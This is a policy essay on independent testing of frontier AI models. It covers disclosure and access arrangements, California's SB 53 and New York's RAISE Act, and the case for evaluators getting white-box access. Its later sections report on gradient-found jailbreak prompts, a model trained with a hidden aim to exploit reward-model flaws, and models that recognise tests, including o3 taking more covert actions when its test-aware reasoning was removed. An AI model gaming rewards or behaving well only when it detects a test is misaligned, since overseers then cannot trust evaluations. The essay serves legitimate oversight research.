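# Independent research capacity and frontier AI policy

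## What independent research on frontier AI is and what it needs

Independent research on frontier AI is the study of the most capable AI models by people who do not work for the companies that build them. These researchers test models before or after release, review companies' safety practices, and measure a model's effects once many people use it. Their results are useful to governments because developers hold most of the detailed information about their own products and have a commercial interest in how those products look.

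A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the boundary moves every few months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it by performance, counting a model if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of tests. Legislators mostly use the amount of computing power that goes into training, which a developer can estimate before the model exists. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, AGORA document archive, 2025), and the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Training compute is becoming a less reliable measure of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the initial "pre-training" run once took 90–99% of the total, but developers now rely heavily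 on synthetic data, training one model on another's outputs, and later rounds of training for reasoning, which legal formulas often don't count.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do (a capability test), what it tends to do (a propensity test), or what its safeguards stop it from doing (a safeguard test). A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with ordinary means such as an internet search. All of these depend on how well the tester draws out the model's abilities, which is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that a low score may reflect poor prompting rather than a weak model.

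Companies publish their own results in two main kinds of document. A system card comes out with a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a longer argument about how dangerous the company's models are and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a risk report every three to six months. Each must cover all publicly available models and some used only internally, and end with a judgement on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that these reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

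### What policymakers want to know

Independent researchers' questions fall roughly into four groups. Current law focuses mostly on the group about dangerous capabilities. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law lists three ways this could happen: the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

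Officials also want to know how strong the safeguards are, since a capable model poses a different problem if an unskilled user can talk past its filters. They also want to know about incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public-records law, so outside researchers will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

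The last group covers effects on society, including what people use the models for, what happens to their work, and whether some users become dependent on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues find that SB 53 does not cover these social harms at all. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests collecting usage figures from the services that host models as well as from developers, because the developer of a freely downloadable model may know little about who is running it.

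### Who tests, and with how much access

Bommasani and colleagues distinguish first-party evaluation, in which the developer tests its own model, from second-party evaluation, in which it hires a contractor, and third-party evaluation, which is done by outsiders with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. They say the advantages of third-party evaluation are that thousands of people are willing to do it, that they have varied backgrounds, and that they are independent. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry association, uses the term "third-party assessment" more loosely, for exercises that its member firms arrange themselves to confirm their safety claims or to bring in methods and expertise they lack. Readers can therefore infer little from the label alone about who chose or paid the tester.

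Testers also differ in how much access they have. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, as any customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With white-box access, the tester has full use of the internals, including the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works), and can retrain the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into graded access levels and adds information and time, which companies also limit. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

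In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download and examine their trained parameters, although the download does not include the developer's training data or internal test results.

### Four senses of "independent"

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which frontier companies largely decide what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. An evaluator can be free of company control over one of these decisions but still subject to it on another, so it helps to distinguish four senses of "independent".

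The plainest form of independence is ownership, which means that the evaluator is not part of the developer. Independence in funding is harder to judge. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees, but it does use "significant free tokens", or model usage that the companies provide for free. This is still a tie to the companies, though a much weaker one than a salary. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models, is a worse case. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that the mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

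An evaluator with its own money may still lack control over access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several governments jointly tested AI agents. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The paper also examines twelve African evaluation projects and finds that teams who designed a test without controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. This finding follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The Kenyan case still shows that a body can be separately owned, publicly funded and credited as an author, yet be unable to show that it could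 repeat the work alone.

The remaining sense of independence is freedom to publish. Contracts sometimes give the developer the right to remove information from the evaluator's report. Anthropic's policy is fairly generous on paper. Outside reviewers of its risk reports may publish anything except confidential information, and the company asks them to comment on whether its own redactions are reasonable. However, confidential information includes a model's architecture, cost and size. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already arisen around these evaluators.

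### What the work takes, and who does it

An outside team needs the model, in one of the forms above, for long enough to debug a test and run it again. It also needs internal information, which Charnock and colleagues sort into training data, the settings of the deployed product, the company's own test results, and details of its safeguards.

Researchers need computing power because a serious test can involve a very large number of queries, and because a team studying an open-weight model has to run it on its own or rented hardware. The shortage is uneven. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources. Researchers also need money for hardware, staff and study participants. The International Network's guide assumes that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, but leaves open whether cheaper versions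 of the standard tests count as good practice.

Independent research also needs legal permission. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a researcher who probes a model risks losing their account or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise or law protecting people who do such work in good faith. Finally, research needs skilled people, and Brundage and colleagues think most governments struggle to recruit and keep them.

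More of one of these inputs cannot always make up for a lack of another. A rich donor can pay for computing power and engineers, but cannot get access to a company's internal test results unless the company agrees.

Universities, specialist organisations and governments all do independent research on frontier AI. University groups study models and publish comparisons of developers, usually with the same access as any customer. Specialist organisations work more closely with the companies. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Governments have their own testing institutes, notably the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The International Network has ten members, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union. They compared testing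 methods at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026).

### Checking one claim

Suppose a company releases a model and writes in the system card that the model gives no meaningful help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. One standard for "meaningful", from Anthropic's policy, is whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

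Anyone with an ordinary account can ask the released model dangerous questions, try known tricks for getting around its refusals, and record the responses. One detailed, correct answer is enough to show that the safeguards can fail, but a hundred refusals show much less, because a model may refuse whether or not it has the knowledge to answer. Limits on how fast a customer can send queries also keep the sample small, and the researcher may lose the account during testing.

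An ordinary account is also enough for an uplift study. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. Suppose each group has 40 people, and 4 succeed without the model and 10 with it. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +31. The company could truthfully report that the model gave no statistically significant help, and a critic could truthfully reply that the data are compatible with 30 extra successes per hundred novices. Only a larger study would settle the question, and its result would still apply only to the model with its safeguards on, because that is the version an ordinary account can reach.

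Outside evaluators need the company's cooperation to measure abilities that the public model doesn't show. The simplest form of cooperation is access to a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. This is still black-box access, but customers don't get it. Grey-box access, which exposes some of the model's internals, often lets an evaluator estimate the probability of a rare answer directly instead of relying on samples. Suppose the model gets a critical step right in 2% of its answers. An evaluator who samples 20 answers has a 67% chance of seeing no correct one (0.98^20), while someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one. Retraining the model on a small set of relevant examples can also bring out abilities that prompting misses, which gives a better upper bound on what the model can do.

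Another worry is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised this about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low measured rate of deception might have reflected awareness of the evaluation. Tools for reading a model's activations may help researchers detect such awareness, though the International Network's guide treats measuring it as an open research problem when the model doesn't express it.

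Other parts of the claim lie in company records, and no amount of probing the model will reach them:

- Did the company test the version it released? Meta once submitted a specially tuned Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the one people could download.
- How much hazardous biology got past the filters on the training data?
- Did other internal tests point the other way, and did the published ones run with safeguards on or off?
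- Which customers have exemptions from the filters, and how well does the company guard the model's parameters against theft?

On questions like these, an outsider must either read the documents or trust the company. For one evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is better than no disclosure, but it is the most limited form in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. An outsider with only customer access can sometimes refute a safety claim, but confirming one requires model internals and records that only the developer can supply.

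### Which input is scarcest

People who want better outside evidence disagree about what is holding it back. Many evaluators say it is access, because the decisive tests need models and information that companies rarely share. Advocates of a safe harbor, whose case Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* takes up, say thousands of capable researchers could already do useful work on released models if they did not fear bans and lawsuits. Many academics put computing power first, since universities cannot run experiments at anything near the companies' scale. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that the main lack is money, because philanthropy is too unpredictable to support a whole field. Some want governments to do the testing, arguing that only a state has both the authority and the security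 clearances to examine the most dangerous capabilities. Supporters of embedded evaluators think evaluators need a view from inside the company, which no outside account or one-week test can give. Others doubt that capacity is the main constraint and argue that the problem is who controls the testing, or whether policymakers act on evidence they already have.

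## How much of the evidence before policymakers comes from AI companies

All of these positions assume that policymakers depend heavily on evidence from AI companies. Several groups have counted who produces the evidence, and their results are more mixed. Outsiders publish most of the detailed work on some aspects of how released models behave, such as bias, while companies supply most of what is known about how the models are built, run and used. The frontier AI laws of California and New York rely mainly on reports written by the companies.

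### Reports on social effects

The most detailed count is in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model. Companies published 155 of these, and universities, nonprofits and government bodies published the rest. The paper also covers 248 later sources, mostly academic papers and public leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 entirely from developers, and 20 from developers who tested other firms' models alongside their own.

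Annotators then scored the reports on seven subjects. A report got 0 for a subject it didn't evaluate, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. On 390 items that two people scored independently, their scores matched 85% of the time.

Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers gathered their material. They scored every release report on all seven subjects, giving zero for any subject it didn't cover, but they found third-party evaluations by searching for each subject, so nearly every evaluation had something to score. Judging by the paper's tables, release reports averaged about 1.7 on the subjects they did cover. Developers therefore leave out a lot, and they also give less detail than third parties on what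 they include.

| Subject | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, companies' release reports | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.70 | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.30 | 162 |
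| Financial costs | 54% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0.13 | 0 |

The last row is the clearest case of dependence on companies. Anyone with an account can prompt a model for hateful text or compare its accuracy across languages, but they can't find out by prompting how many people labelled the training data, in which countries, or on what terms. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on moderation labour, costs, infrastructure and where their data came from. Outsiders can estimate energy use if they know the hardware, but the estimate also depends on the data centre's location, and one interviewee said that some computing providers won't reveal even the zip code.

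Scores varied widely between companies. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 and Meta's 1.18, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's and 0.51 for Anthropic's. xAI scored zero on every subject for all three of its models.

Scores have fallen over time, most clearly for environmental costs. The average of the paper's quarterly scores for that subject fell from about 1.7 for the 17 models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for the 47 released in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell less, from about 0.9 to 0.6, and the score recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the data. A changing mix of developers could explain some of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

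The researchers also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, and some were frank about the reasons. One, who works at a company, said that "the environment has become a touchy subject". Another said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". The researchers found the ten through their own contacts, so the interviews can't establish how common these motives are, but the accounts fit the pattern in the scores. Environmental reporting is clearly feasible, since developers used to do it.

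The study has two limits that matter for frontier policy. The scores measure how much detail a report gives, and a detailed report can still describe a bad test. The researchers also left out the joint safety tests that METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research run with developers, because these cover topics such as biosecurity, which fall outside the study's seven subjects. Third parties' high scores therefore can't be assumed to hold for tests of dangerous capabilities, the main concern of the new laws.

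### What companies disclose about themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual index, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their flagship models, including their data, risk mitigation and economic impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and training compute.

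The 18-point fall overstates the change. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria and that it also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is large. Scores also vary widely between companies. Stanford University (2025) describes a top group scoring around 75, with IBM highest, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15. IBM's score suggests that a company can survive commercially without keeping everything secret, although IBM isn't competing at the frontier in the way OpenAI or Anthropic is.

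Even this outside measurement starts from company material. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 firms wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and the index team prepared the other six. A low score often means that policymakers have no evidence on the point from anyone, which is different from relying heavily on company evidence.

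Companies hold the records because they build the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. Most of the rest were collaborations between the two. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and four with open-source training code. For several of the largest systems, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training dataset sizes or training duration. The model counts come from a list that Epoch AI staff compile by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art performance and citations, so they don't cover every model.

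Outsiders can estimate some of what companies don't disclose. Epoch AI estimates training compute from a company's hardware or the model's structure, and when neither is possible, it estimates it from benchmark performance. Outsiders have no comparable method for finding out what was in the training data.

### Who writes the research

Policymakers can also draw on published research. The companies' share of it depends on whether it is measured by number of papers or by influence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. About two-thirds of these, 795, had university authors.

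Other researchers cite the companies' work far more than academic work. When Strauss and colleagues credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, corporate papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations and academic papers averaged 22. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected far more citations than any of the six universities. The true lead is probably larger, since the dataset omits OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. The dataset also omits system cards, the company documents an official is most likely to read.

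The companies' influence is concentrated in two fields: testing models, usually before release, and alignment, which means training them to behave as intended. Just 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones covered high-risk uses and effects after release, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only six corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none covered addiction or attachment to a chatbot.

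The percentages are rough because they come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts. A study of medical diagnosis counted only if it used a word such as "hospital" or "clinician". Universities, which have no product to protect, did only slightly better than the companies. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' neglect of the subject to commercial incentives, and the academics' neglect partly to a lack of data. User logs, incident reports, internal test results and the datasets used to fine-tune a model stay with the developer. Outsiders have to work from press reports of incidents or the few collections of chat logs that have become public.

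Citations between researchers are only an indirect guide to what policymakers read. Counting the sources cited in bills, committee analyses and official reports would be a more direct measure, although it would miss private briefings and lobbying. The answer can be different in a single case, such as California's SB 53. According to the bill's findings, as recorded in the AGORA archive, the legislature relied on the California Report on Frontier AI Policy and on testimony from legislative hearings. University researchers and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote the report, and a California State Assembly analysis described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The most visible advice behind the law therefore came from outside the industry. Part of that advice was that there is "systemic opacity in key areas" and that government should make companies publish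 more.

These counts show who supplied a piece of evidence or declined to, but they cannot show that a company misled anyone. Showing that policymakers were misled would also require evidence that the company's account was wrong or incomplete, that officials relied on it, and that they would have decided differently with a better one. A developer's figures may be accurate, and officials may ignore a large independent literature. Cases where outside and company findings differ are better evidence on whether company accounts are wrong.

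### Laws that depend on company reports

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes company reporting central to oversight. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties for the developers concerned: publish a framework for managing frontier risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The official digest of the California Legislature's *SB 53* describes the risk assessments sent to the state as summaries concerning the developer's internal use of its models.

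California law requires a developer's report on a new model to cover its capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, mitigation measures and third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Unless the outside evaluator publishes separately, readers will know its findings only from the developer's summary. The law also protects whistleblowers, who can provide information that management didn't write.

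This was a deliberate choice. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and the Assembly analysis calls its successor, SB 53, a "very light-touch approach" that uses transparency to hold developers accountable. The California Report had recommended "trust but verify". SB 53 gives officials much more material, but most of it comes from the companies the state is supposed to check.

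New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments brought the act closer to California's law after Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Large developers must publish and follow their risk frameworks, and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours; California's is usually 15 days.

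New York's version has more room to develop than California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs, so its funding doesn't depend on their goodwill. But legislators removed a requirement in the original bill that large developers hire third-party auditors. The office will therefore start with company documents, and how far it can check them will depend on the rules it writes and the staff it hires.

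Proposals for federal rules often depend on information from developers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require developers to tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models. This is important for a government to know, and only the developers have the records.

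### Measurement, permission and interpretation

Policymakers can depend on a company for its measurements, its permission or its interpretation of results, and each kind of dependence needs a different remedy.

Policymakers depend on company measurements when only the company can observe something, such as misuse of a live service. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, discuss a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described threats it had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and the development of guidance and control software for conventional weapons in Yemen. They say that such reports help to ground AI policy in real cases. Outsiders could hardly have found these cases by testing the model, because the evidence was in customers' use of it. But the report covers only what Anthropic detected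 and chose to publish, so policymakers can't use it to estimate how common such misuse is, or whether it is more common on a competitor's service.

Giving universities more money or computing power would do little about this. Strauss and colleagues propose compulsory, tiered access to usage records, loosely modelled on the reporting of financial trades. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The measurements would still come from the company's own systems, but people outside the company could analyse them.

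Outsiders who depend on a company's permission can do the measuring themselves, but the company decides whether they may start and what they may publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared the terms for outside testing at eight developers in late 2025. At OpenAI, evaluators who tested a released model could publish without approval, but those who tested it before release worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed consent to publish. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a company review, with possible redactions. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, required no approval once the model was out. The institute recorded no outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Several of these entries rest on the companies' own answers to a survey.

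A company can also allow outside testing but keep control of the conclusions. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods and handed over their analyses and raw data. Company staff then rated the severity of the harms against the company's risk framework and wrote the reports, without naming the testers. OpenAI lets evaluators check its summary of their findings for factual accuracy, but it has the final say over what goes into the system card. Interpretation matters most when results are ambiguous, as in the uplift study with 40 people in each group. Officials can avoid relying on the company's interpretation if they receive the underlying results and employ people who can judge them.

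The summaries of internal-use risks that developers give California involve all three kinds of dependence. The models may be unreleased, in which case outsiders can't test them without the developer's permission. The developer also carries out the assessment and decides how to summarise it for the state.

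## The case that access to models is the main shortage

Developers decide whether outsiders may test an unreleased model, how much of it they see and for how long. People who consider access the main shortage argue that tests through a restricted interface miss dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour, and that more money or staff would not help an evaluator find them through the same interface. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says short testing windows, limited connections and expensive tests all arise because companies grant access voluntarily, which forces evaluators to stay on good terms with them.

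O'Brien argues in *Evaluation Awareness* that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's CAISI all lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. If O'Brien is right, neither specialist expertise nor, in CAISI's case, official status has been enough to secure that time and access.

### What a restricted interface hides

Casper, Ezell and colleagues set out the technical argument for greater access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, as far as the public knew, companies gave outside auditors little more than black-box access. Testers can try only the inputs they think of, out of an almost unlimited range. Black-box testers also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter that an attacker might get around, because they see the two as a single object.

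Full access allows a much more powerful search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A computer can use the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, to work towards such a prompt instead of guessing. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this method. The attackers developed the prompts on an open-source model and found that they also worked on the two closed ones. This supports the claim that internals matter, but it also shows that outsiders can sometimes find attacks without seeing the internals of the model they are testing.

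A model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Through an interface, the auditor can only hold many conversations and look for slanted answers. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether they reveal if a user is conservative or liberal. If nobody can find that information there, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to it.

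*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it shows how a system behaves in practice, works on any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum can still be too little for some questions, such as whether a model has a hidden aim.

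Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make a similar case for general-purpose models and add that access to a model's internals helps establish whether it complies with regulation. The literature on this side comes from a small group of people. Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, co-wrote the 2024 paper. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent papers would provide.

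### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues turned the general complaint about limited access into specific levels that an evaluator can request. They treat model access, information about the model and time as separate dimensions and combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
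|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model before release, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a helpful-only version; versions from earlier in training | Broad topics in the training data; standing instructions given to the model; assertions about internal test results; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retraining on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings for tools and deployment | At least 20 business days |
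| AL3 | Activations and gradients; retraining towards any goal the evaluator specifies; direct testing of the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |

Moving up the levels is meant to reduce two kinds of error. One is the false negative, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Deeper model access helps most here. It lets evaluators retrain the model and attack its internal states, and such attacks have exposed behaviour in open-weight models that ordinary queries missed. Information helps too, since an evaluator who knows which hazardous topics were in the training data knows where to look.

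A false positive occurs when the evaluator overestimates what the model can do. A team with enough time can repeat a surprising result to check whether it was a fluke. Casper and colleagues point out that information about the training data can also reveal contamination, where a model has already seen the test material and its score reflects memory more than skill. Charnock and colleagues argue for these effects from earlier studies and don't measure how far error rates fall from one access level to the next, so the levels are a more reliable guide to what evaluators receive than to how accurate they will be.

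Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside evaluators had a week at most, about a quarter of the time in even the lowest level, AL1. Charnock and colleagues say that teams with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems, but lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. Apollo suspected that the model had recognised its tests, and a suspicion like that calls for a new experiment.

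An evaluator can partly make up for a shortage on one dimension with more of another. Output probabilities, for instance, save time on sampling. But some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves), are very hard to find by querying, even for someone who has read all the training data. More access is also of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to use it.

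Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Companies have provided most of its parts at one time or another, including retraining and output probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of how the filters worked. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

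### An experiment with a planted objective

The closest thing to a direct test of the argument is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained a model to have a hidden aim and then asked teams of researchers to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing supposed flaws in these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from the graders and not just a set of habits.

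Four teams, who knew nothing about the aim or the training, had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, wrote prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret.

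The result fits the access argument well, but it comes from only one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The design also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, since the same teams had both. The data may have been unusually revealing, because the researchers had planted documents in it that described the flaws. If a model developed a hidden aim by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. Two of the three methods don't require access to the model's internals, so the experiment supports giving evaluators more information at least as strongly as it supports giving them white-box access.

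### Models that recognise tests

The case for deeper access has grown stronger as models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass a black-box evaluation, and more queries of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

O'Brien cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but judging by these figures, an evaluator who relies on the model to mention its suspicions would probably miss most of them.

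Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Working with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model during tests for covert rule-breaking. When the researchers removed passages reasoning that it was being tested, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Customers can't normally edit a model's reasoning like this, so an outsider without OpenAI's cooperation could have measured the 13.2% rate but not how much it depended on the model recognising the test.

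Reading a model's reasoning is not always enough either. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in only 0.8%. Another method, which translates activations into text, found signs 16% of the time when the model had not mentioned being tested. These percentages depend on how well the tools work, and Casper and colleagues had warned that methods for reading internals were imperfect. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased, which is better evidence that the patterns affect behaviour than a reading of the activations alone.

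Apollo concludes that outside evaluators should get the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to retrain it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company uses a tool to suppress test awareness in its own evaluations, outsiders should have an equivalent. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it specialises in testing for deception. But its argument rests mainly on the companies' own experiments, and Anthropic evidently thought a black-box test of its models was insufficient.

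### What outsiders get now

Late in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's survey of companies found that access arrangements varied widely, but none went beyond black-box access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave at least some evaluators a helpful-only version and switched off the filters, for up to three weeks. Google DeepMind switched off the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave evaluators three to five weeks. xAI reported giving unnamed evaluators a helpful-only model for more than five weeks. Charnock and colleagues thought no frontier company had allowed more than 20 business days. xAI's access would have exceeded that, but the only evidence for it is the company's own survey answer.

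Companies also limit how many queries an evaluator can send. Google DeepMind and xAI set higher limits for evaluators than for customers, while Z.ai said it had no cap. According to Axios, testers in July 2026 often shared a single rate-limited connection, and some had days to study a model instead of the weeks they once had.

These limits multiply. Suppose five teams equally share a connection that allows 1,000 test runs a day, and each has 100 tasks to run. In five days, each team can run every task 10 times. If the model does something dangerous in 1% of its attempts at a particular task, a team has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. With 20 days, the chance rises to 33%. If the team also had the connection to itself, it could run each task 200 times and would have an 87% chance, with no change in its skill or in the model.

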